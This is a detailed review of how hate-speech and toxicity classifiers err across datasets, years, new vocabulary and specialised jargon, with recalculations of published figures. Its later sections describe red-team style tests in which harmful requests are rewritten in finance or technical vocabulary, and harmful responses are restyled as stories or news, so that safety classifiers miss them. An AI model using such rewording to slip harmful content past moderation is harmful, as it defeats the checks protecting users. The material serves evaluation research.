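Two of the four datasets, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), contain mostly implicit hate, which conveys prejudice without slurs or open insults. Civil Comments has longer, explicit comments, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless texts wrongly flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts missed.

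| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 |
| Google Natural Language | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 |

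OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. To fit the reported accuracy of 70.3%, it would have to be about 54%.

All five services missed more hate in ToxiGen than in the explicit datasets, and all five flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts. Some of these errors come from the cutoff. Perspective missed 75% of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower cutoff would have caught more of it while also raising more false alarms. Google's AUROC on HateXplain was only 0.52, so a new cutoff would not help there.

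The best service also depends on how common hate speech is. Amazon was the most accurate on Civil Comments, where half of the test comments were hateful. If only 2% were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about 20% of the comments Amazon flagged would be hateful, compared with 33% for Perspective, though Perspective would miss more hateful comments.

### Swapping the name of a group

Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of group names by replacing the name of a minority in a sentence with that of the corresponding majority group and comparing the scores of the two versions. They used 25,738 pairs built from simple templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Because only the name changes within a pair, the dataset's definition of hate and the difficulty of its texts cannot explain a difference in scores.

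difference = score with majority name − score with minority name

A negative result means the minority name raised the score. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. If a service gave "my neighbour is straight" a score of 0.30, a shift of 0.24 would put "my neighbour is gay" at 0.54, above a cutoff of 0.5.

Names for LGBTQ+ people raised scores in all five services. Amazon's scores rose most for Muslim and Jewish names, though only in harmless sentences. Names for Asian people had little effect, and names for Latino people often lowered the score. The effects were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because those sentences already scored close to the maximum. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected overall.

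Group names don't explain all the false alarms about minorities. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its scores for texts about Muslims were also poor, but swapping Muslim names had less effect than Hartmann and colleagues expected. They suggest the service may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam".

They also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision, using Shapley values. The method hides different combinations of words and averages how much the score changes when a given word reappears. As an invented example, take a text with just two words, "gay rights". The service gives it 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.50 with only "gay" visible, 0.10 with only "rights" visible, and 0.40 with both. The contribution of "gay" is

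½ × [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.10)] = 0.35

and the same calculation for "rights" gives −0.05. In the audit, names such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to missed hate. These rankings cover only the texts that the services got wrong, so they don't show how often the same words led to correct decisions.

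### Why the services made errors

Two of the researchers then classified the causes of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral statements containing a group's name made up from 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of false alarms. Another 6 to 9% were counter-speech, replies that challenge hate speech and often repeat its words. Up to 10% were reclaimed slurs. The researchers could see the Shapley values as they worked, which may have led them to blame particular words more often.

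They also disagreed with some of the dataset labels, judging 2 to 13% of the "false alarms" to be real hate and 7 to 12% of the "missed hate" to be harmless. A service that correctly followed a sensible definition would still be marked wrong on these cases.

Implicit hate made up 19 to 28% of the misses. One ToxiGen text, for example, links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist but names no race and contains no slur.

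A rewriting experiment gives more direct evidence that hate is harder to detect without explicit words. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 openly hateful tweets without the slurs and direct insults, keeping the target and the hateful intent. Human checkers accepted 375 of the rewrites. HateBERT, a BERT model further pretrained on abusive text, scored 0.56 on these after training on explicit hate. The researchers' own model, which is trained to give the same answer when the part of its internal representation that stands for style changes, scored 0.76. The rewrites were all hateful, so this test can't show whether the better model also raises more false alarms.

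Between 8 and 15% of the hate speech that the services missed referred to its target in an indirect or unfamiliar way. The share was highest for Amazon, and the terms it failed to recognise included slurs.

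## Hate speech across six years and with new words

Unfamiliar terms should become a bigger problem as a classifier ages, because people invent insults and give ordinary words insulting meanings. "Gammon", for example, means ham but is now also a political insult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on this problem. They first compared the models' scores on Reddit posts from different years, then checked whether replacing an older word in a sentence with a new one changed a model's answer.

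The models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, smaller open models such as FLAN-T5 and mT0, four RoBERTa models fine-tuned to detect hate speech, and two commercial services, Perspective and OpenAI Moderation. All date from 2024 or earlier. The prompt listed two labels to choose from, "respectful" and "toxic", with no definition or examples.

### Scores by year

The first experiment used 3,000 posts, scored separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over the period, while its F1 on the other posts stayed near 0.74. Most models did worse on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017 and better on the others.

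Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to outdated word associations. The models have seen far more text in which "gammon" is a food, so they fail to recognise the insult. This is a reasonable guess. If it is right, the models should miss a growing share of the hateful posts, but F1 alone can't show whether they did. The same pattern would appear if hateful posts became a smaller share of the data, as in the earlier example with two batches of 1,000 comments.

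### How much the base rate explains

*Hatevolution* doesn't give the share of hateful posts in each year, but its scores are enough to estimate it. The calculations in this part are not from the paper.

FLAN-T5-small scored exactly 0 on hateful posts in all six years, so it seems to have answered "respectful" every time. If *q* is the share of posts that are not hateful, a program that always gives this answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of *q* on those posts. Its F1 on them is therefore

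F1 = 2*q* / (1 + *q*), which gives *q* = F1 / (2 − F1)

FLAN-T5-small labelled every post non-hateful. Its F1 on non-hateful posts was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which implies that their share of the sample, *q*, was 0.505 in 2017 and 0.706 in 2022. The score rose by 0.16 only because hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to 29%.

Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), who made the dataset, report a change in the same direction in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. In their full collection of 15,000 comments, attacks made up 51.9% of the 2017 comments and 38.7% of the 2022 comments.

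GPT-4o's error rates in 2017 can be found using its F1 scores. For either class, F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*), where *c* is the number of posts in that class that GPT-4o classified correctly and *e* is its total number of errors. This total is the same for both classes because a missed hateful post is also a post wrongly called respectful.

1. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.762 on hateful posts means that it caught 1.6 hateful posts for every error.
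2. Its F1 of 0.737 on the others means that it passed 1.4 harmless posts for every error.
3. In a sample of 1,000 posts, that makes 250 errors, 400 hateful posts caught and 350 harmless posts passed.
4. The sample would contain 495 hateful posts and 505 others, so GPT-4o caught 81% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 31% of the rest.

Now suppose that these two rates had stayed the same until 2022, when 1,000 posts would contain 294 hateful ones. GPT-4o would catch 237 of them, miss 57 and flag 216 harmless posts. Its F1 on hateful posts would be

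2 × 237 / (2 × 237 + 57 + 216) ≈ 0.635

The reported score was 0.603, so the change in base rate alone accounts for about four-fifths of the drop. The table repeats the calculation for every year.

| Year | Share of posts hateful | Reported F1, hateful | F1 expected with 2017 error rates | Hateful posts caught | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 81% | 31% |
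| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 88% | 36% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 87% | 36% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 81% | 34% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 85% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 81% | 36% |

GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. The rest of the drop comes from extra false alarms, which also explain why its F1 on non-hateful posts stayed near 0.74 when the change in base rate should have raised it to 0.78. Outdated associations could cause false alarms too, for example when a group reclaims a slur. But comments from 2017 make up less than 5% of the full collection, so the test set probably contains under 150 of them. That gives each 2017 rate a margin of error of about ten points, so the rise in the false-alarm rate from 31% to 36% could easily be chance.

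The same method gives mixed results for other models. Each cell in the next table compares 2017 with 2022.

| Model | F1, hateful | Hateful posts caught | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49 → 0.44 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 → 0.53 | 87% → 93% | 66% → 67% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |
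| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72 → 0.50 | 79% → 70% | 41% → 45% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large as their example of the decline, but its error rates hardly changed. In both years, it was nearly as likely to flag a harmless post as a hateful one. The two FLAN-T5 models seem to have become worse at catching hateful posts. That may be a real effect of time, or the 2017 posts may have been easier for these closely related models.

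All these percentages are estimates. The researchers discarded any answer other than the two permitted words, so FLAN-T5-small's score may exclude some posts, and the true base rates could differ slightly.

### What the Reddit posts contain

The posts are also a poor test of changes in English vocabulary, because very few of them were written in English. Of the 3,000 comments in Haber and colleagues' test set, 2,476 are in Indonesian and 37 are in English. Haber and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the comments into English so they could try an English model. Di Bonaventura and colleagues say they used the dataset's "English version", which is presumably this translation.

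If so, an Indonesian insult coined in 2021 reached the models as Google Translate's English version, which could have been a familiar insult or nonsense. Translation seems to lose some information in any case. An English model that Haber and colleagues fine-tuned on the translations caught 50% of the attacks, while an Indonesian model fine-tuned on the originals caught 68%. The two models differ in other ways, so translation may not explain the whole gap.

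The way that Haber and colleagues collected and labelled the comments limits the test further:

- They found 9,000 of the 15,000 comments by searching for 229 insulting terms. An attack that used only newer words would not have matched.
- The label is "online attack", and 71% of the attacks target an individual. Only 9% target a social group, so most of the "hateful" posts are not hate speech in the usual sense.
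- The collection runs to the end of August 2022, and the annotators labelled comments from all years together. Their labels therefore can't show how people's idea of what is offensive changed between 2017 and 2022.

The posts' dates also don't suit a test of ageing. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, after the last post, so it covers the whole period of the posts. GPT-3.5's data ends in September 2021, so 2022 is a fairer test for that model. By the calculation above, GPT-3.5 caught 94% of hateful posts in 2021 and 93% in 2022.

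### Classifiers trained on particular years

A fine-tuned classifier is more likely to get worse over time than a zero-shot one, because its labelled examples come from a particular period. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which hate-speech models lost more than 10% of their macro F1 on texts from well outside the training period.

*ParsHate* (2026) reports a larger loss with Persian texts from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on an earlier dataset, PHATE, had a macro F1 above 88 on texts from 2020 to 2022, which are close in time to its training data. On texts from 2013 to 2015, it scored between the mid-50s and mid-60s. Because the loss is on older texts, it matters more to a historian searching an archive than to a moderator. A change in the share of hateful texts could also explain part of the difference.

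Training on all the years gave steadier results. The best model trained this way, a version of Llama 3, had an overall macro F1 of 79.0, compared with 74.8 for the PHATE model. Models trained on a single year scored 63.5 to 67.7. The single-year models had fewer examples, so a larger training set may have helped as much as a wider range of dates.

### Replacing one word with a new one

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids the problem of changing base rates by comparing two versions of the same sentence. In each of its 341 pairs from Reddit, a word that emerged between 2020 and 2023 replaces an older word or phrase with the same meaning. In an invented example, "he was up all night reading bad news" becomes "he was up all night doomscrolling". Since the meaning stays the same, the label should too. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the two sentences different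 labels.

The new words are of three types. Lexical ones are new words or phrases, such as "long covid". Morphological ones combine or modify existing words, as "doomscrolling" does. Semantic ones are existing words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for a car with an internal combustion engine. The table gives flip rates in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | All pairs | Lexical | Morphological | Semantic | Macro F1 |
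|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 16.0 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 0.49 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 14.0 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r1 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Perspective | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.48 |

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. OpenAI Moderation had a flip rate of zero, but so would any program that gives every sentence the same label. Its macro F1 of 0.48 is consistent with labelling every sentence "not hateful", which would give an F1 of 0 for one class and about 0.97 for the other. If it did, the formula used for FLAN-T5-small implies that only about 6% of the pairs (21) are hateful. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model also had a flip rate of zero, but it gave a usable answer to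 both sentences in only about four pairs.

A model that rarely flags anything will tend to have a low flip rate, even if it doesn't always give the same answer. If a model flags a share *s* of sentences at random, its expected flip rate is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 9.5% for a model that flags one sentence in 20 and 50% for one that flags half. Perspective flagged few of the Reddit posts in the first experiment, which may partly explain its low flip rate here. But it also had the highest macro F1, so it was not simply leaving every sentence unflagged.

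The differences between types of new word are too small to mean much. Averaged over the 20 models, the flip rate was 6.5% for morphological words, 6.4% for lexical ones and 5.3% for semantic ones. Judging from the percentages, there are only about 47 semantic pairs, so one flip changes a model's rate by about two points. The hardest type also varied by model, with GPT-4o flipping most often on morphological words and FLAN-T5-xl on lexical ones.

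A flip means one of the two answers is wrong, but the wrong one may be the answer to the older wording. GPT-4o flipped on about 32 pairs, and only about 21 pairs in total are hateful, so at least a third of its flips must be on harmless sentences. Most of the new words are not insults either. The experiment therefore measures how stable a model's labels are when an ordinary word changes, and gives little evidence of whether the model would recognise a new slur.

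It also has no control for rewording in general. Replacing any word, even with an old one, could flip the label of a sentence near the boundary between "respectful" and "toxic". Swapping in a familiar synonym would show how many flips to expect without new vocabulary. The dates of the words offer a rough substitute for that test. GPT-3.5's training data could have included words from 2020 but not those that emerged in 2022, yet the model's flip rate was 12.4% for both years. It was higher, 21.8%, for words from 2021. With only about 100 pairs a year, these rates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that a word's absence from the training data is the main cause of flips.

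### Ordinary words that became insults

Words like "gammon" cause a different problem because they have gained a derogatory meaning but kept their harmless one. Franzese and colleagues compiled a list of 19 such English words, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "karen" and "curry". A word list must include "snowflake" to catch the insult, but it will then also flag remarks about the weather, much as "mine" caused false alarms in mining reports.

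To find these words, Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words. They kept words that had both an offensive and a harmless dictionary meaning and appeared both in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. Further filtering left 522 words. They asked two versions of Gemini 3 to mark the hateful ones twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. Words marked as hateful in only one of the two roles became candidates.

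On average, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and two runs of different models shared about 5%. Franzese and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times, kept the 23 words that both models had found at least once, and removed four of them by hand. A language model asked only once for a list of new insults is likely to leave out many, as King and colleagues found with people.

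All 19 words changed from harmless to derogatory. This pattern is partly because the older texts are newspapers, which seldom printed open insults, so the method could hardly find a slur that had become harmless. Franzese and colleagues suggest using the list to test how well classifiers separate the two meanings, but this has not yet been done.

When a slur is entirely new, the problem is instead that the word list lacks it. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports from earlier research that detectors become less effective over time, especially for hate against communities absent from the data used to build their word lists. Some people also use coded language to avoid moderation, so hateful vocabulary can change faster than other vocabulary.

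### Whether ordinary benchmarks predict these results

Most hate-speech benchmarks are static, meaning that their texts stay the same after publication. If models rank differently on them than on dated posts or new words, a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model will cope with change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the rankings of their 20 models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

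The table gives their correlations with 90% confidence intervals. It also gives correlations recalculated from the macro F1 scores in the same paper, and the two sets are quite different.

| Static benchmark | Dated posts, as published | Dated posts, recalculated | New words, as published | New words, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.70 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) | 0.66 |
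| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | 0.70 | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | 0.75 | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.66 | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) | 0.57 |

Every published interval includes zero, so even the published figures don't establish that good benchmark scores go with bad results on changing language. The figures are also consistent with no relation, and most are consistent with a weak positive one.

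The recalculated correlations are all clearly positive. The published ones must contain an error or use a ranking that the paper doesn't describe. The same mismatch appears for two static benchmarks, HateCheck and Dynabench, where the published correlation is 0.39 but the correlation calculated from the scores is 0.93.

Even with a correlation of 0.70, a static benchmark isn't a good guide to the best model. Much of that correlation comes from models such as FLAN-T5-small, which do badly on everything. Among the 12 models that scored highest on the dated posts, the correlation between those scores and HateCheck scores is −0.17. GPT-4o came first on the dated posts but fifth on HateCheck and eleventh on Implicit Hate. RoBERTa models took the top three places on HateCheck but came ninth to eleventh on the dated posts.

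Those RoBERTa models were trained on sentences that people wrote to fool earlier versions, so they may be better suited to HateCheck's deliberately difficult sentences than to Reddit comments. The difference in results may therefore not be due to time. The Reddit posts also differ from the benchmarks in their original language and in the definition of the hateful class.

A benchmark can misrepresent real use even when its texts are recent. *HateDay* (2025) tested detectors on a sample representative of a single day on Twitter and found that academic datasets greatly overestimate the detectors' performance in practice. This was partly because the detectors confused hate with merely offensive language, and partly because the datasets emphasise different target groups from those that people attack most often. A new sample every year would keep a benchmark current, but each sample would also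 have to resemble what people post.

In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose generating test texts by simulating users with different personas. They report that these texts are about as varied in language and topic as datasets compiled by people. New tests would then take little work to produce, but a language model can't be expected to use an insult that became common after it was trained unless someone supplies it.

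## Toxicity tests rewritten in the vocabulary of other fields

Instead of writing new test texts, researchers can rewrite old ones in the vocabulary of another field. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, did this with four benchmarks that test whether language models produce harmful text. In each, a model responds to an input and a classifier scores the response:

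- RealToxicityPrompts gives the model passages to continue, some of them toxic. Gugg and colleagues used 1,000. Perspective API scores each continuation, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.
- ToxiGen supplies hateful and neutral sentences, 6,541 in this version. A RoBERTa classifier looks for toxicity in the response.
- DoNotAnswer has 939 harmful instructions, and a classifier called Longformer decides whether the model refused.
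- HarmBench asks for harmful actions. The study used 200 requests, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model judges whether the response complied.

GPT-4o rewrote every input for finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering, and was instructed to keep any malicious intent. Claude 3 Haiku then compared the harmful inputs with their rewrites and graded the rewrites from 1 to 5. Average overall quality ranged from 3.5 for ToxiGen in chemical engineering to 4.5 for HarmBench in social media. Gugg and colleagues report no check by human readers, and they did not grade the neutral rewrites.

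Five older models responded to the inputs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the last four with about seven billion parameters each.

### An odds ratio from two rates

Gugg and colleagues compare the original inputs with each rewritten set using an odds ratio. The odds of a harmful rating are the share of responses rated harmful divided by the share that are not, and

odds ratio = odds with original inputs / odds with rewritten inputs

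A ratio above 1 therefore means fewer harmful ratings after rewriting.

On HarmBench, Mistral complied with 89.0% of the original requests and 15.2% of the versions rewritten in finance vocabulary. The odds of compliance were 0.890 / 0.110 ≈ 8.1 for the originals and 0.152 / 0.848 ≈ 0.18 for the finance versions, so the odds ratio is about 45. The compliance rate fell by a factor of only about six. The odds ratio is much larger because odds rise faster than rates when rates are high.

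### Results by benchmark

The table gives the percentage of responses rated harmful, averaged over the five models using the rates in the paper's appendix. For DoNotAnswer, the table gives the percentage of instructions that the models did not refuse.

| Benchmark | Original | Finance | Social media | Sports | Chemical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | 3.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
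| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ToxiGen, hateful | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGen, neutral | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DoNotAnswer | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| HarmBench | 36.1 | 14.3 | 25.6 | 38.0 | 42.3 |

Gugg and colleagues found statistically significant drops in toxic ratings on RealToxicityPrompts in all four fields, but the counts are small. Judging by the reported standard deviations, there were about 220 toxic prompts, so the five models together produced about 40 toxic continuations from the original prompts and about five from the chemical engineering versions.

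On ToxiGen, so few responses to the original inputs were toxic that the rate could not fall much. The paper reports an odds ratio of about 7.2 for neutral inputs in both finance and chemical engineering and calls this a significant increase in harmful ratings, but it defines a ratio above 1 as a decrease. The appendix figures also show a decrease. With the original neutral inputs, 0.1% of Mistral's responses and 0.3% of DeepSeek's were rated toxic, and in the two rewritten sets the rate was 0.000 for all five models. The ratio probably depends on a handful of responses, so it is poor evidence of a change in either direction.

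The changes on DoNotAnswer were modest. Gugg and colleagues name social media and sports as the significant ones, although the appendix shows the largest change in chemical engineering.

Averages are least informative for HarmBench, where the models differed widely. The next table gives the percentage of requests with which each model complied.

| Model | Original | Finance | Social media | Sports | Chemical engineering |
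|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Mistral | 89.0 | 15.2 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2 | 17.5 | 19.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek | 31.5 | 29.5 | 15.0 | 32.0 | 40.5 |

Gugg and colleagues use Cramér's V to summarise how much a model's results depend on the field. It is 0 if the rate is the same for every version of the inputs and 1 if the version completely determines the rating. Mistral had the highest value, 0.55, mostly because of finance. Without the finance column, its value falls to about 0.19.

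The paper's text does not mention this drop. It describes the HarmBench odds ratios as mostly close to 1, except for social media at 1.55, but the average rates in the appendix give a ratio of about 3.4 for finance.

### Whether domain vocabulary fooled the classifiers

Gugg and colleagues conclude that current safety classifiers "are easily fooled by domain-specific vocabulary", which would mean that they miss toxicity when the usual words are missing. But the study ran the classifiers on the models' responses and never on the rewritten inputs alone. A model asked to continue a crude insult may write another insult, but if the same hostility is in the language of a quarterly report, it may write more of the report. Perspective would then be right to give the second response a lower score.

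Other results in the paper suggest that the responses matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, the models summarised the original inputs instead of responding to them. The share of Mistral's outputs rated toxic rose from 1.4% to 34.3% on ToxiGen's hateful sentences and from 5.9% to 24.4% on the toxic RealToxicityPrompts passages. The inputs and classifiers were the same, so the increase came from what the model wrote.

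Toxic ratings also fell for the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which had no malicious intent for technical terms to obscure. In chemical engineering, arguably the most technical of the four fields, harmful ratings rose on both DoNotAnswer and HarmBench. The classifiers may still have missed some harmful responses there, but jargon did not generally lower the ratings.

GPT-4o may also have softened the inputs while rewriting them. Claude's grades protect against this only partly, because a grade of 4 out of 5 doesn't show that a passage is as toxic as the original. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) reports that language models tend to write toxic text with less variety than people do.

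Scoring the rewritten inputs directly, and asking people to label the same texts without seeing the originals, would separate these explanations. Suppose that people call 195 of 200 original passages toxic and the classifier flags 190. The finance versions could then give any of these results:

| People call toxic | Classifier flags | Likely reason for the lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 80 | The classifier misses toxicity in financial language |
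| 85 | 80 | The rewriting removed much of the toxicity |
| 190 | 185 | The models' responses were milder |

This works for Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier, which can score any text. The other two classify how a model responded to a request, so people would have to label responses instead.

Perspective will be available for this test only until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues discuss what the service's closure means for research that relied on it as a measuring tool in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

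### The same harmful response in another style

No published study seems to have rewritten a toxicity test in the vocabulary of different fields. The closest, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changed the style of responses. It had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People then labeled the rewritten versions, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, so the rewriting had preserved the harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each of four safety classifiers missed.

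| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The first classifier, which Gugg and colleagues used for HarmBench, missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses when they were told as stories, up from 6, which shows that wording alone can cause it to make errors. Its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%, so it was flagging fewer responses of both kinds, and a lower cutoff might recover some of the misses. None of the styles had much effect on Llama Guard 3.

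This makes Gugg and colleagues' explanation more plausible for HarmBench but does not provide evidence about Perspective, which produced their clearest result. Even for HarmBench, stories differ from plain answers in more than vocabulary.

### Moderation classifiers on technical vocabulary

Other studies have tested moderation classifiers on texts from specialised fields without pairing each text with an ordinary-language version. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. One request is for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. A classifier that interprets the word only in its everyday sense could easily miss the intended deception.

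Their test set has 2,275 items, including harmless requests that use similar terms. The table shows F1 in per cent for classifying requests, alongside the average on six public benchmarks.

| Classifier | Public benchmarks | Financial | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 32.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Azure | 48.1 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
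| ShieldGemma (9B) | 68.4 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.9 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |

Perspective detects rude and abusive language, so it can miss a polite question about hiding losses. It scored very low on technical language, but it also scored only 9.6 on HarmBench's requests and 4.1 on WildGuard's, which are not specialised. Rewriting the question in plain English would probably not help Perspective detect it.

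WildGuard did about as well on technical requests as on the public benchmarks. HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier was similarly consistent on responses, with an F1 of 64.5 on the technical set and an average of 64.6 on the public ones. These comparisons are rough because base rates may differ between the sets, but they don't suggest that safety classifiers generally fail on technical vocabulary.

Choi and colleagues' classifier, ExpGuard, had an advantage because it was trained on data made in the same way as the test data. When the technical examples were removed from its training data, its F1 on requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. The eight-point gain from those examples may come partly from learning the labelling rules. Three language models supplied the labels, and people with professional experience checked only the finance items. Some labels are debatable, such as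 "harmful" for a question about arbitrage betting, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge isn't always illegal.

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that the effect of a field depends on the classifier. They had language models write safe and unsafe texts based on each field's safety policies. WildGuard had a higher F1 on finance (86.5) than on social media (74 to 76), while Llama Guard 3 (8B) had a lower F1 on finance (49.6) than on social media (61 to 64). The kinds of harm also differ between fields, so these scores don't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

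Technical language can also cause false alarms. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, labelled 6,533 code-review comments and 4,140 chat messages written by software developers. Perspective's precision was 0.76 on ordinary online comments, 0.71 on the chat messages and 0.40 on the code reviews. Most of the five tools they tested wrongly flagged remarks about killing a process, deleting dead code or creating a dummy file as toxic. Like the chess terms that Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh studied, these words have a different meaning in their field.

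As with chess, the rarity of toxic comments also lowers precision, since Perspective originally flagged only 3,213 of about 1.34 million code-review comments. Sarker and colleagues sampled all of the flagged comments but only a small fraction of the rest, so recall on all comments is unknown.

Another of the tools, a neural network trained on general online comments, had a recall of 0.83 on ordinary comments but only 0.29 on code reviews. Retraining it on the labelled code reviews raised its F1 there from 0.41 to 0.88. Some of that gain must come from learning the researchers' labelling rules, under which "stupid me" is not toxic.

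### Agreement between toxicity classifiers

Gugg and colleagues also ran all four of their classifiers on every response and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two classifiers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The highest value was 0.38, between Longformer and the Llama 2 classifier on HarmBench. Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier reached 0.33 on RealToxicityPrompts, but most pairs were below 0.2, and kappa between Longformer and Perspective was close to zero on all four benchmarks.

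The classifiers measure different things, so they can disagree about the same text. Longformer may label a harmless continuation of a passage as harmful because it is not a refusal, while Perspective correctly rates it as not rude. Gugg and colleagues instead take the disagreement as a sign that there is little consensus on what is harmful.

Kappa is also low when one classifier flags far more than the other. Suppose one flags 300 of 1,000 responses and the other flags five, all among the 300. They agree on 70.5% of responses, but chance alone would give 69.8%, so kappa is only 0.02. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that the two would rank the responses differently.

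Even tools for the same job can have low agreement. In the software study, Perspective and the neural network had a kappa of 0.50 on chat messages and 0.23 on code reviews. Two tools trained on the same online comments agreed better, with a kappa of 0.76 on chat messages and 0.60 on code reviews.

A prompted language model used as a judge can rate the same responses differently when its prompt changes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a judge's prompt on responses from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The range averaged 13.4 percentage points across the six models, and rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing could move the result by 10.8 points on average.
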